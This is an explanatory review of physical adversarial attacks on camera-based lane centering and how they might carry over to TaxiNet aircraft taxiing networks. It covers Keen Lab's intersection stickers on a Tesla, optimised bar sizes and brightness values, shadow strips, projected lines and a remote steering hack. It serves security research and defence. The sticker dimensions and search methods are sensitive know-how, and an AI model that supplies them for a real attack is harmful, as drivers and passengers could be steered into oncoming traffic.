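# Lane-line sticker attacks on Tesla Autopilot as precedent for taxiway centerline tracking

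## How a car and an aircraft steer by a painted line

Lane centering is driver assistance that steers a car to keep it in the middle of its lane, usually by finding the painted lines in a camera image. Engineers have built experimental systems that similarly steer an aircraft on the ground along the taxiway centerline, the painted line it follows between runway and stand. Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) reports that a few small stickers on the ground at an intersection caused a self-steering Tesla to enter the oncoming lane. How far this result applies to aircraft depends first on how each vehicle uses painted lines to steer.

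### From camera to steering wheel in a car

Many times a second, a lane-centering car finds the lane lines, works out a path between them and turns the wheel. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) describes how the lines are usually detected. Software crops the camera image to the road surface. A neural network, a program trained on examples, then marks the points that belong to lane lines, and a curve-fitting step joins those points into smooth curves. Because lane lines change little from one frame to the next, many of these networks also use information from earlier frames to steady the result.

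The next module draws the desired path, typically halfway between the left and right curves, and computes a steering angle to keep the car on it. Many cars do this with a PID controller, which corrects for the present error, the error accumulated so far and how fast the error is changing. Others use model predictive control, which simulates the car's motion a little way ahead and picks the best steering. The car then carries out the command, subject to a limit on how fast the steering angle can change. On the models that Sato and colleagues worked with, the limit is 0.25° per control step of 10 milliseconds.

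Because of that limit, the steering angle can change by at most 1.25° before the next camera frame arrives. At 45 mph, this moves the car sideways by no more than 0.3 millimeters, even if the lane detector was badly wrong in that frame. A mark on the road therefore has to keep the detector wrong over many consecutive frames to push a car out of its lane.

Tesla's 2018 system followed the same outline with more intermediate steps. Tencent Keen Security Lab reverse-engineered the software of a Model S (version 2018.6.1) and traced how it processes a camera image of 1280 by 960 pixels. After a step that adjusts its brightness range, the image enters one large network that serves many tasks. The network's lane output is a grid of 416 by 640 numbers that maps where lane paint probably lies in the image. Further code finds lanes in this grid, uses control points to turn them into curves, filters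 out false positives and assigns each lane a type. It then adds the lanes to a continuously updated virtual map of the surroundings, along with the road shoulders and a history of earlier lanes. The controller locates the car in this map and chooses a steering angle, which a separate program sends to the power steering.

Not every current system steers by detecting lane lines. openpilot, the open-source driver-assistance software from comma.ai that Sato and colleagues attacked, did so in its early years, but comma.ai later trained a network to output the path a human driver would take. This method became an option in March 2021 and the default for steering in July 2022, according to Harald Schäfer of comma.ai in *Autonomy*. *Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the recent production model, which has a vision encoder that condenses the camera images, a second network that combines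 them over time, and a "plan head" that outputs the path. It keeps its lane but cannot turn at intersections. The 2020 attacks on openpilot therefore targeted a design that comma.ai has since replaced. The older kind of design is still in use, however. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025), a comma.ai paper, describes most self-driving systems as relying on hand-coded perception outputs and engineered rules.

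### TaxiNet: a wing camera and two numbers

Pilots normally keep an aircraft on the taxiway centerline by eye. An automatic system could use GPS, but even the best GPS has limited accuracy and can lose its signal. Boeing's patent *Aircraft positioning on a taxiway* (Staudinger, Callahan and colleagues, 2021) gives these limits as the reason for adding cameras. TaxiNet is Boeing's experimental neural network for tracking the centerline, and the name also covers research versions that others built later. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), by Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, including a Boeing researcher, compares this type of system to the lane-keeping assistance already used in cars.

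Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, worked on Boeing's own version, which Boeing developed for a program of the US defense research agency DARPA. A camera on the right wing faces forward. From each image the network estimates two quantities:

- **Cross-track error** is the sideways distance of the aircraft from the line it should follow, in meters. In the patent's convention an aircraft whose center is 1.0 m to the right of the line has an error of 1.0, and one that is 1.2 m to the left has an error of −1.2.
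- **Heading error** is the angle between the aircraft's direction and the direction of the line, in degrees.

A controller turns the two estimates into a steering angle. In Boeing's system, this controller was separate handwritten code with no learning in it. Boeing required the whole system to keep the aircraft within 1.5 m of the centerline at all times. Fremont and colleagues relaxed this requirement for tests that began up to 8 m off the line. In those tests, the aircraft had to come within 1.5 m in the first 10 seconds and stay there for the rest of a 30-second run. TaxiNet often failed, for example where another runway crossed its path. When Fremont and colleagues replayed the failed runs with the true values in place of the network's estimates, the controller met the relaxed requirement every time, so the failures came from the network's reading of the image.

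In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) tested a 24-layer TaxiNet network, which takes color images of 360 by 200 pixels, on 11,108 images from Boeing. On average, its estimates were off by 1.185 m for cross-track error and 7.86° for heading error. The first figure is uncomfortably close to 1.5 m, but an average over separate images does not translate directly into the path of a moving aircraft, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. The paper uses looser limits, also from Boeing. An aircraft more than 8 m from the line has left the taxiway, and one with more than 35° of heading error becomes hard to maneuver.

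Results for "TaxiNet" come from more than one system. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes a related taxiing system for an unmanned aircraft, with about 100 layers, more than two million adjustable parameters and a PID controller. The network in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) sorts each image into one of five ranges of cross-track error and one of three ranges of heading error, instead of estimating exact values. Boeing's patent covers a more elaborate design, with partly overlapping views from cameras on both wings and a Kalman filter, which blends each new estimate with earlier ones to reduce the effect of a single outlier.

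Researchers at Stanford built a much smaller version that can be analyzed mathematically, and many later studies use it or its set-up. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) uses a simulated Cessna 208B Grand Caravan, a single-engine propeller aircraft, in the flight simulator X-Plane 11. The aircraft taxis at 5 m/s and takes one picture a second. Software crops out the sky and the aircraft's nose, converts the rest to grayscale and divides it into 128 square boxes of 256 pixels each. It keeps only the average of the 16 brightest pixels in each box. The network receives these values as an image of 8 by 16 pixels, shifted in brightness so that the average is always the same.

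This preserves the paint and discards most of the pavement. Any other bright patch in a box would survive just as well. Julian and colleagues note that real taxiways have features missing from their first tests, such as skid marks, reflective puddles and paint spots. The system did well in those undisturbed tests. Across 400 simulated runs that started up to 5 m off the line, the aircraft was on average 0.287 m from it after 20 seconds, and never more than about 1 m.

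The simulated aircraft taxis along runway 04 of Grant County International Airport, so the line in these pictures is a runway centerline, although the papers often call the pavement a taxiway.

### The Stanford control law with numbers

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, give the rule that turns the two estimates into steering:

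φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

Here p is the cross-track error in meters, θ the heading error in degrees and φ the steering angle in degrees. The rule is a proportional controller, so the correction grows in proportion to the error and doesn't depend on earlier images. Julian and colleagues had used different gains and a rudder command instead of a steering angle (r = 0.015d + 0.008θ, where d is the cross-track error). Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, kept the gains of 0.74 and 0.44.

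Take the starting point that *SAVER* (2024), a toolbox for checking neural networks by sampling, uses for the same aircraft: 5 m off the line and 10° of heading error. Count the right side as positive. The aircraft is then 5 m to the right and points 10° further to the right, away from the line. The rule gives

φ = −0.74 × 5 − 0.44 × 10 = −3.7 − 4.4 = −8.1°,

a turn to the left. Katz and colleagues also give the equations of motion, which take the aircraft's speed as 5 m/s and the distance between its front and back wheels as 5 m:

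p ← p + vΔt sin θ

θ ← θ + (v/L)Δt tan φ

With one-second steps, the aircraft drifts out to 5.87 m in the first second because it is still pointing the wrong way, while its heading error falls from 10° to about 1.8°. The turn computed from the next image is therefore gentler, at −5.2°. The offset peaks at about 6.0 m after two seconds and falls to just below 1.5 m by ten seconds. These figures assume that the network makes no errors on any image.

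Suppose the aircraft is exactly on the line and the network wrongly returns p = 2 for one image. The rule steers 1.48° to the left. If the following images are read correctly, the aircraft strays about 0.24 m before it returns. But if every estimate stays 2 m too high, the aircraft settles 2 m to the left of the line, because the network reports zero error only there, and it remains in violation of the 1.5 m requirement. These figures are calculated from the published equations and have not been tested. Like the car's steering limit, they suggest that an isolated bad frame does little harm compared with a lasting bias. However, the equations don't limit how fast the steering may change, and at one image a second, a single mistake affects the steering for far longer than it does in a car.

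### A drawn line against a bare distance

A lane detector outputs marked pixels or curves, so a person can overlay them on the camera image and check whether they lie on real paint. Software can check them too. Tesla's filter for false positives is possible only because the lanes at that stage are shapes with a position and a type.

TaxiNet returns two numbers, and neither shows which mark the network relied on. An estimate of 2.0 m could come from the centerline, an edge line or a smear of rubber. Identifying the mark requires a separate tool. *VeriX* (2022) presents a method for explaining a network's decisions and tries it on a taxiing network, to find the parts of the image that mattered for its cross-track estimate.

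The Tesla result may not apply directly to TaxiNet. Keen Lab's stickers worked because the car added them to its map as a lane. The basic TaxiNet has no map or lanes to which a false lane could be added, but it also lacks the filters that might reject a false line. In this respect, TaxiNet is closer to today's openpilot, which computes a path from the image without using lane lines as an intermediate step, than to the car that Keen Lab tested.

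### Terms for attacks and tests

An **adversarial example** is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a neural network give a wrong output. Keen Lab's report includes a well-known case in which a network labels a photograph as a panda with 57.7% confidence, then as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence after faint, carefully computed noise is added, though a person sees no change. Fremont and colleagues distinguish such pixel-level changes from the failures they looked for, which arise from ordinary things like the aircraft's own shadow. Such a shadow is not an adversarial example, even if it misleads the network, because nobody arranged it.

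An attacker can alter the lines on a road in two ways. A **fake-lane attack** adds marks that the system misidentifies as a line it should follow, such as the stickers at the intersection. A **lane-removal attack**, which Keen Lab calls an "eliminate lane attack", adds marks that stop the system from detecting a real line.

A **white-box** attacker or tester knows the network's internals, while a **black-box** one does not. Sato and colleagues assumed a white-box attacker, and since openpilot's code is public, anyone can study how it processes an image. Keen Lab could not read the internals of Tesla's network, so the team fed in altered images and kept the changes that moved the output in the desired direction. In safety analysis, Păsăreanu and colleagues needed only black-box access to estimate how often TaxiNet errs, but they needed white-box access to check individual images at run time.

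In a **closed-loop** test, each steering command changes what the camera sees next. If a mark shifts the detected lane to the right, the car steers right, and the following frames show more of the road on that side, where the mark may look different or drop out of view. Tests on stored photographs omit this feedback. A network can perform well on every photograph and still steer the aircraft off the pavement through a series of small errors, which is why Julian and colleagues argue that robustness on individual images does not establish safety in a closed loop.

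## The Keen Lab tests on a Tesla Model S

Keen Security Lab (Keen Lab), a security team at the Chinese company Tencent, carried out one of the few attacks on lane centering that made a production car steer itself into the wrong lane. The team had already broken into Tesla's Autopilot computer remotely and presented that work at the Black Hat security conference in 2018. For its 2019 report, it used a Model S 75 with Autopilot hardware 2.5 and software version 2018.6.1. The report covers images that switch on the windshield wipers in dry weather, marks on the road that mislead the steering, and remote control of the steering wheel with a gamepad. The road marks are the most relevant to taxiways, and the wiper tests show how the team searched for them. The gamepad hack was a separate experiment, although one press account merged it with the road marks.

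### Trial and error on a sealed network

Tesla's networks were a black box to the team because Tesla had converted much of the arithmetic to 8-bit integers and compiled some layers into private code. The team tested each altered image on the car's own computer, and each test took at least a second, which ruled out methods that need enormous numbers of tests.

Keen Lab succeeded with particle swarm optimization, which starts with 50 candidates, each a random change to an image, and tests them all. In every round, each candidate moves partly toward the best version it has reached and partly toward the best that any candidate has reached. The wiper network scores the likelihood of rain from 0 to 1. One search found changes that a person could hardly see but that raised the score for a dry scene from 0.0113 to 0.8204, and the wipers started.

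An attacker cannot recolor every pixel of a street, however. To trigger the wipers from outside the car, the team put a television in front of it and used the search to adjust the picture on the screen. Fine speckle had little effect, probably because the camera could not resolve it, but a coarser pattern resembling water or stone worked. Marks on a road are subject to the same limit, and perspective also changes their shape as the car approaches, so the lane tests used a few simple shapes.

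### Erasing a line took conspicuous patches

The team first tried a lane-removal attack, looking for small marks that would make the software miss a clearly visible line. It ruled out covering the paint or blinding the camera because either would defeat any lane detector.

Keen Lab first took stored camera images and changed only the pixels on and around the left lane line. Strong noise erased the line from the detector's output, while weaker noise left the output almost unchanged. A set of patches around the line also erased it, so the team copied that arrangement onto a real road. The car's central display then showed only the right line.

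The attack therefore worked in the physical world, but the team rejected it as impractical because even these patches, the smallest change that had succeeded, were conspicuous enough to alert a driver. The team concluded that Tesla's detector was robust in ordinary conditions, without strong light, rain, snow, sand or dust. It suspected that Tesla had trained the network on many broken and partly covered lines, which is plausible but untested, since the team never saw the training data. The published evidence covers only the detector and the display. The team did not report how the car steered after the line disappeared.

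### Three squares in an image, stickers at an intersection

The detector was so good at finding damaged lines that it might also find lines that were not there. The team added three tiny squares to a camera image, and the software detected a lane line with high confidence.

For the road test, Tencent Keen Security Lab stuck small stickers on the ground in an intersection, where the painted lines stop at one side and resume at the other. The lab reports that the software first treated the stickers as a continuation of the line on the car's right, and the car followed them toward the left. Halfway across, the software detected the real line on the far side that should have been on the car's left and treated it as the right-hand line too. The car then drove into the oncoming lane.

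So the stickers only had to bridge the gap. Beyond it, the car stayed in the wrong lane because the software had placed a real painted line on the wrong side of the car. Tesla's filter for false positives did not prevent this, nor did the checks that the software applied to some values before using them in its map.

Several news reports misdescribed the experiment. CyberScoop's *'Small stickers' were enough to trick a Tesla's autopilot* said three stickers were placed "over road markings". GearBrain's *Hackers trick Tesla Autopilot to swerve into opposite lane using white stickers* said the stickers altered the shape of existing markings. The Register's *FYI* said the three small squares were on the ground, although the team had drawn them in an image. FreightWaves' *Researchers trick Tesla Autopilot using stickers on the road* correctly described stickers in an intersection that the car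 mistook for an extension of a lane.

The stickers at the intersection were in a gap with no real line, so the test is not evidence that false marks can lead a car away from a clearly visible line. The team did not report testing whether such small marks could pull the same car off a continuous painted line.

### The gamepad needed a hacked computer

CyberScoop also attributed the swerve to a firmware vulnerability that gave outsiders remote control of the steering. This confuses the swerve with a separate gamepad demonstration, which did not involve lane detection. For that demonstration, the team took full control of the Autopilot computer over a 3G or Wi-Fi connection. It then changed the program that sends commands to the power steering, so that a phone could relay the gamepad's movements. The team could turn the wheel without restriction when the car was parked and at high speed with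 adaptive cruise control on. In one state that the software apparently took for automatic parking, the gamepad worked up to about 8 km/h.

Tencent Keen Security Lab states that the sticker attack needs no access to the target car's computer. The team used privileged access in its research to feed in altered images and read the detector's output. Anyone preparing marks in this way would need the same access to a similar car, but the car that later drove over the marks could be running unmodified software.

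Software updates therefore affected the two attacks differently. Tesla said it fixed the main vulnerability behind the gamepad hack in 2017 and released another security update in 2018. Firmware release 2018.24 removed the flaw that had given the team full access to version 2018.6.1. Fixing such flaws ends remote control and makes the detector harder to study, but it does not change how the detector responds to a sticker.

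### Searching for the least visible mark

Members of Keen Lab later worked with university researchers to search systematically for fake-lane attacks. In *Too Good to Be Safe* (USENIX Security, 2021), Jing, Tang and colleagues used the same car model, hardware and software version as the 2019 report. They first covered each of the three front cameras in turn and found that only the main camera affected lane detection.

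The search treated each mark as a thin bar on the ground, with its size and position in centimeters, its angle in degrees and its extra brightness on a scale from 0 to 255. A model of the camera converted the bar into changed pixels. This let the researchers test thousands of bars in stored images and then measure out the best one on real pavement. They ranked the candidates by a score:

S = V_lane / V_marks

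V_lane, the visibility of the false lane, is the sum of the detector's confidence over all the pixels it assigned to the lane. V_marks, the visibility of the marks, is the sum of the added brightness over all the pixels the marks changed. If the detector found no lane, the score was zero. A bar half as wide changes about half as many pixels, so if it still produces the same false lane, V_marks is about half as large and the score about doubles.

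V_marks only approximates what a person would notice. It depends on how many pixels a mark fills in the camera image, so it falls with distance, and it does not account for where a driver is looking. Jing and colleagues relied on photographs to judge that the marks were hard to notice, and did not test them on drivers.

The researchers compared five search methods, and particle swarm optimization reached the highest scores. They also tried starting with a large bar and shrinking it one dimension at a time, which took 1,262 runs of the detector to reach a score of 369. Particle swarm optimization reached 450 in 87 runs because it adjusted all the dimensions together.

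Jing and colleagues repeated the search on five camera images. In each of them, the detector had found no lane on the relevant side before they added a mark. The best single bars were these:

| Scene | Width | Length | Added brightness (0–255) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, bright ground | 1 cm | 117 cm | 12 | 579 |
| Clean, bright ground, other objects in view | 5 cm | 59 cm | 28 | 177 |
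| Clean, dark ground, other objects in view | 3 cm | 72 cm | 12 | 315 |
| Underground garage, clean and dark | 1 cm | 133 cm | 7 | 563 |
| Dirty, bright ground, other objects in view | 1 cm | 83 cm | 25 | 108 |

All the bars are long and narrow, like small lane lines. Scores were highest on clean ground with nothing else in view. Dirt and clutter reduced the score to as little as a fifth, mainly because the marks had to be brighter or the false lane was weaker, but they did not protect the car.

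The angle of the marks mattered more than the number of bars, and using anywhere from one to five bars made little difference. For marks on the left, the average score stayed between 466 and 539 at angles up to 20° from the car's direction, then fell to 268 at 30°. Marks on the right scored lower throughout, from 293 at 0° to 177 at 30°. The effect of angle limits an attacker, because a false line has to point away from the correct path to lead a car off it.

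### From images to white stickers

The researchers then put white stickers on a road surface, using either a single strip 1.5 m long and 1 cm wide, or two strips of the same width, each 0.4 m long, with a 0.7 m gap between them. They could not precisely reproduce the faint brightness steps from the search, because brightness on a road depends on the light and the material. The white stickers stood out more than the best marks in the images.

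The researchers drove toward the stickers from 15 m away to 3 m away and saved 60 outputs of the lane detector, about one every 20 cm. With a single straight strip, the false lane was detectable over most of that range and strongest between 12 and 5 m. The two shorter strips worked best between 7 and 5 m. Strips at 15° and 30° produced a clearly weaker lane than straight ones, as in the image tests. The single strip worked about equally well in bright and dark surroundings, while the pair produced a stronger lane in the dark at distances of 7 m or more.

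A car at 40 km/h takes about 1.1 seconds to cover the 12 m between the first and last readings, so the false lane could persist over the many consecutive frames needed to steer a car off course.

These results describe only the detector's output, so Jing and colleagues returned to an intersection to test whether the car would follow the false lane. The car approached in auto-steer mode at an average of just over 40 km/h, with the center line correctly identified on its left. Just before the intersection, the detector picked up the false lane and the car began to swerve. As it moved left, the software reassigned the center line to the car's right side. Without anyone touching the controls during the maneuver, the car ended up 5.1 m from its correct path, more than two and a half times its width, and continued in the oncoming lane.

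The sequence closely matches the 2019 account. Jing and colleagues do not say whether they filmed a new drive or analyzed the earlier one, so the two publications may describe a single demonstration. Even if they describe separate drives, these were not independent replications, because the same laboratory tested the same software version.

### Was the detector too sensitive?

The title of the 2021 paper sums up the authors' view that Tesla's detector failed because it was so good at finding lines that it accepted small markings no driver would take for a lane.

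This reflects a trade-off, because road paint wears away and cars and dirt cover parts of it. A detector that requires strong evidence will miss a worn line, while one that accepts weak evidence will find it but also mistake some cracks and strips of tape for lines. The 2019 results fit this pattern, since the team needed conspicuous patches to hide a real line but only small marks to create a false one. In the underground garage, a bar 1 cm wide and seven brightness steps above the floor was enough.

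The evidence falls short of proof because nobody made the detector less sensitive to see whether the false lanes disappeared. The lane-removal and fake-lane tests also used different marks and no common measure of visibility, so comparing them depends on the team's judgment. Jing and colleagues left attacks on real lane lines, including dark marks that cover part of a line, for future work.

The detector's sensitivity also explains only part of the swerve, because the rest of the system then followed the false line out of the correct lane. A controller that relied less on the detector might have kept the car straight for the short distance across the intersection. Jing and colleagues suggest defenses at both stages. The detector could reject lines that are far too narrow or turn too sharply, or be trained on images that contain such marks. The controller could check the lane against oncoming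 traffic, radar or GPS, and hand control to the driver if something looks wrong. They did not test these defenses. A rule against narrow lines could easily discard worn paint as well, which a sensitive detector is meant to pick up.

### Could a driver have reacted in time?

Tesla's main defense of its system is that the driver can take over, but Jing and colleagues argue that the driver would not have enough time. They state that a car at about 40 km/h needs 0.918 seconds to move 5.1 m sideways, and cite reaction times of 1.20 to 1.35 seconds for unexpected events.

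The 0.918 seconds cannot describe a swerve that starts from straight driving. A car with constant sideways acceleration a moves a distance of y = ½at² in time t, which gives

a = 2y/t² = 2 × 5.1 / 0.918² ≈ 12.1 m/s².

Tires on dry pavement can normally provide about 8 to 10 m/s² of acceleration. This calculation also understates the acceleration needed, because it leaves the car moving sideways at high speed. To straighten out in the oncoming lane within the same time, the car would need about 24 m/s².

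The figure does fit a car that is already pointing 30° away from its correct path. At 40 km/h, or 11.11 m/s, such a car moves sideways at 11.11 × sin 30° = 5.56 m/s and covers 5.1 m in 0.918 seconds. Jing and colleagues do not show their calculation, but the match to three digits suggests they used this one. It leaves out the time the car takes to turn 30°, during which a driver could notice the turn.

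A more realistic estimate depends on how hard the car turned. At a sideways acceleration of 3 m/s², a firm but ordinary turn, the car would take about 2.6 seconds to move 5.1 m over and straighten out. With the tires at their limit, it would take about 1.5 seconds. Both times are longer than the reaction times in the paper, so the claim that a driver cannot react before the maneuver is complete does not hold.

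The swerve is still dangerous despite the error. In the 3 m/s² case, the car is already 2.2 to 2.7 m off its path when a driver responds 1.20 to 1.35 seconds after the swerve begins, and it could easily be across the center line. The cited reaction times come from a study of braking, and a driver with both hands on the wheel might resist the turn sooner. An inattentive driver might respond much later, and Jing and colleagues reasonably expect attention to drop when the car steers itself. They did not measure how drivers responded to the stickers.

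### Tesla's reply and Keen Lab's diagnosis

Tesla did not dispute that the stickers worked. In a reply that Tencent Keen Security Lab published with the findings, Tesla called the lane test "not a real-world concern" because a driver can override Autopilot with the steering wheel or brakes and should always be ready to do so. Tesla said the researchers had placed tape on the road or altered lane lines. "Altered lane lines" fits the lane-removal test better than the intersection test.

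Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, publicly praised the researchers' work, The Register reported. Tesla told FreightWaves that the report did not qualify for an award from its program that pays outsiders for finding security flaws, but had taken extraordinary time, effort and skill. Enrique Dans, a professor at IE Business School, took Tesla's side in the same article and compared the altered road to a booby trap. On this view, carmakers cannot be expected to guard against every way of sabotaging a road.

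When Jing and colleagues later reported their own results, Tesla confirmed that the attack could change the behavior of a car in auto-steer mode. It repeated that drivers must pay full attention and mentioned no plan to fix the problem.

In Tesla's argument, the driver is the last check, but Keen Lab wanted another check in the car. Its report traced the failure to steering that relied on camera-based lane recognition alone, although the car also had radar and ultrasonic sensors. Those sensors cannot detect paint, so adding their data to the lane detector would not by itself expose a false line. More specifically, the team recommended that the car recognize oncoming lanes. It could then ignore stickers that led into one.

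The recommendation is sensible, but it is harder to establish that only vision influenced the steering, because the team did not analyze Tesla's controller in detail and treated it as a black box in the attack. The team's direct evidence is that nothing else in the car overrode the false line at the intersection.

### One car model and one software version

Both publications concern a Model S 75 with hardware 2.5 and software 2018.6.1. Jing and colleagues wrote that their method could be applied to other vehicles. They planned to study openpilot and Apollo, another self-driving system, but tested neither in the paper. The car drove into the oncoming lane at intersections, where it had no continuous line to follow.

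Neither publication gives a success rate, the number of times the car crossed the intersection or the number of sticker arrangements the researchers tried first. One filmed swerve shows that the attack was possible, but not whether it works almost every time or needed many attempts and favorable light. For the 2021 paper, the researchers carefully varied angle, distance and light, but they measured the effect on the detector's output, not on the car's path.

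### How Tesla's system has changed

Tesla has since replaced much of the kind of software that Keen Lab studied. The changes came first to Full Self-Driving (FSD), its more advanced driver-assistance package, which also works on city streets under the driver's supervision. According to the release notes in Tesla North, version 10.11 of the FSD beta stopped building lanes from dense grids of points and instead used a new network to predict each lane as a connected series of points, including lanes that cross one another. The 2018 detector had produced a broadly similar grid, which other code then assembled into lines.

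Version 10.69 then added coarse map data about the number of lanes and how they connect. Tesla reported 44% fewer lane-layout errors and smoother control before the lanes came into view (Tesla North, *Tesla FSD Beta v10.69 Release Notes*, 2022). Such map data could help at an intersection because it gives the car some information about where its lane continues when there is no paint. It might therefore have helped against the Keen Lab stickers, but Tesla's figure comes from ordinary driving, not deliberate attacks.

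Tesla kept an older design longer for highway driving. FSD Beta version 11 replaced a highway system that was "over four years old" and relied on several networks that each processed a single camera or a single frame, according to Not Tesla App's *FSD Beta v11 Release Notes*. The new system combined video from several cameras and depended less on lanes. Teslarati reported that Tesla began the rollout in November 2022. The old system therefore dated from 2018 or earlier, around the time of the software in the Keen Lab tests.

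By 2026, Tesla was describing FSD as an end-to-end network, trained as a whole to turn camera images into driving decisions. A June update improved how well the network interpreted three-dimensional geometry, according to Tessie's *Version 2026.14.6.11* (2026). An August update added navigation and routing to the vision-based network so that the car could deal with blocked roads and detours (Tessie, *Version 2026.15.7*, 2026). The first customers received FSD version 15 on November 21, 2026. Faisal (2026), in *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim*, reported that it upgraded every part of the driving network, with a new vision encoder trained on millions of internet videos.

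Tesla says that version 15 is 25 times better on critical interventions, when a driver has to step in to prevent something dangerous. Nedelea points out in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that Tesla has not published the starting rate or the driving conditions. Even a precise figure would be weak evidence about stickers. Deliberate marks on a road are rare in normal driving, so a network can improve greatly on common hazards and still be vulnerable to such marks.

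The product has also changed. Tesla included Autosteer, its lane-centering function, in every new car for nearly seven years, but in January 2026 it kept only adaptive cruise control as standard, Electrek (2026) reported. Buyers in the United States and Canada now need a $99-a-month FSD subscription to get lane centering, according to CBT News, and Tesla has discontinued the Autopilot and Enhanced Autopilot packages. California had objected that the name "Autopilot" was misleading, and Ro (2026), in *Tesla discontinues the Autopilot feature on its US vehicles*, considers this a likely reason for the decision. In October, Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* that Tesla had renamed FSD "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe after similar criticism from Germany.

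A limited search of research papers from June 2025 onward found no repeat of the Keen Lab test on a Tesla. Other teams have attacked lane centering with road patches, shadows and projected lines, but those results do not show how FSD version 15 would respond to small stickers at an intersection. Testing only its vision network on altered images would not show this either. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites work by Wang and colleagues in which attacks that caused more than 70% misdetection in one component could still fail against a complete driving system, because tracking, planning and control compensated for the errors. The 2018 software failed in a complete car on a real road, and only a similar test would show whether the current software also fails.

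## Later attacks on lane centering: road patches, shadows and projected lines

After Keen Lab's sticker test, other researchers misled lane-centering systems with printed road patches, sunlight and projectors. Some of these attacks add a false line, some make the system detect a real line as bent, and some corrupt its whole estimate of where to steer. In two studies, a false line of light on the ground made a real car leave its lane. One line came from a projector at night, and the other from sunlight shining through gaps in a shadow. The remaining evidence comes from simulators, stored images, test platforms and errors that researchers fed directly into a car's software.

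### False lines beside real ones

Keen Lab's stickers bridged a gap in the paint. Sato and colleagues tested a harder case, a road that already has clear lines. They took 40 ten-second recordings from a Toyota RAV4 in California, half on highways and half on local roads. They tried to push openpilot both left and right in each recording, for a total of 80 scenarios. An attack succeeded if it moved the car sideways by 0.735 m on a highway, or 0.285 m on a local road, within 2.5 seconds. Those distances take a typical car over the edge of its lane, and 2.5 seconds is the average driver reaction time they used.

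One of the attacks added a solid white line to the images, using the best of many positions tried. A line confined to 12 m of road succeeded in 2 of 80 scenarios (2.5%), while one confined to 36 m succeeded in 54%. Keen Lab's stickers covered less than 5 m, so the gap in the paint probably mattered a great deal to the Tesla result. The comparison is loose because it involves two different systems.

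*Negative shadows* are false lines made of sunlight. An object beside the road casts a shadow with long gaps, and the light in the gaps forms bright strips on the pavement that resemble lane paint. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024, updated 2026) describes a search for effective strips using the outputs of three lane detectors. The researchers then tried the strips on openpilot without using any knowledge of its internals.

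In the driving simulator CARLA, the strips made openpilot miss a left turn, drift into oncoming traffic or run off the road. The team tested strips 25 to 35 m long at speeds of 10 to 60 mph. Violation rates reached 100% for the left turn and the oncoming lane. With 35 m strips, the average across all three situations was 93%. This is hard to reconcile with the team's description of the off-road case as low-risk except at 35 and 60 mph. Attacks on faster cars generally needed longer strips.

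A single strip never caused a violation. openpilot detected it as a lane line, but then treated the space between the strip and the curb, or between the strip and a real line, as drivable and soon returned to its lane. The car left its lane only when a second, parallel strip formed a false lane with the first. This protection depends on a lane having two sides, and a taxiway centerline is a single line, so the road result doesn't show whether an aircraft system would have the same protection.

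The team also tested a Comma 3X, the comma.ai device that runs openpilot, first on a model road 1.65 m long. The device mistook brighter strips for lane lines sooner. It traveled 63.5 cm before making this error at about 40 lux (a unit for the light falling on a surface), compared with about 10 cm at 757 lux.

For the full-size test, the team mounted the device in a 2022 Honda Civic and drove at a closed site. openpilot detected the painted lines correctly at first. It then mistook one strip for a line, then the other, and steered between the two until the car hit cardboard barriers. This is strong evidence that the attack is physically possible, because the light, camera, software and steering were all real. However, the team reports that the painted lines were 1.6 m apart, which is less than half the width of a standard 3.6 m highway lane and narrower than the Civic (about 1.8 m). A system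 may be more likely to stop following real lines when the car does not fit between them. The team describes only one sequence of events and gives no success rate.

The team used openpilot 0.9.5, from late 2023, after comma.ai had made direct path prediction the default. They attribute the swerve to misdetected lane lines, but the bright strips seem to have misled the path estimate too. This makes the result more relevant to TaxiNet, which also makes its estimate without detecting a line first.

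A driver might not have noticed the strips. People who watched simulated drives noticed them 20% of the time in clear weather and 15% on a wet road. In clear-weather videos without strips, they reported something odd only slightly less often, 14% of the time. However, they were watching recordings of a car moving at 8 to 10 km/h, not driving.

### Projected lines

Ben Nassi and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel had already projected false lane lines in 2020. IACR (2020), an association of cryptology researchers, circulated an abstract in which the team describes showing "phantoms", images without depth such as a projected person, road sign or lane, to a Tesla Model X and a Mobileye driver-assistance unit. The Model X had the same generation of Autopilot hardware as Keen Lab's Model S. Paganini (2020), in *Phantom of the ADAS*, reproduces the team's summary, in which projected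 lanes caused the car to cross the yellow line. The team did not need knowledge of Tesla's network or a long search for a pattern.

In the Ben-Gurion University experiment described in Ars Technica's *How a $300 projector can fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, an assistant held the projector because local law ruled out using a drone. When the car headed the wrong way, the driver braked and took over. The article treats this as what should happen. But the driver was taking part in an experiment and presumably expected trouble, so the quick recovery is weak evidence of how ordinary drivers would react.

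Later accounts changed some details. *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (2021) describes the test as using a Model S and a drone at night. Lou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving*, list the need for darkness as one of the method's practical limits.

A rough calculation explains that need. One of the team's projectors was rated at 100 lumens. Spread over 2 m² of road, that output adds at most 50 lux. Sato and colleagues use 15 lux for sunrise or sunset and 1,210 lux for midday under cloud. The projector would therefore more than quadruple the light on the road at sunset but add only about 4% at midday under cloud, and far less in direct sun. Negative shadows, by contrast, require sunshine.

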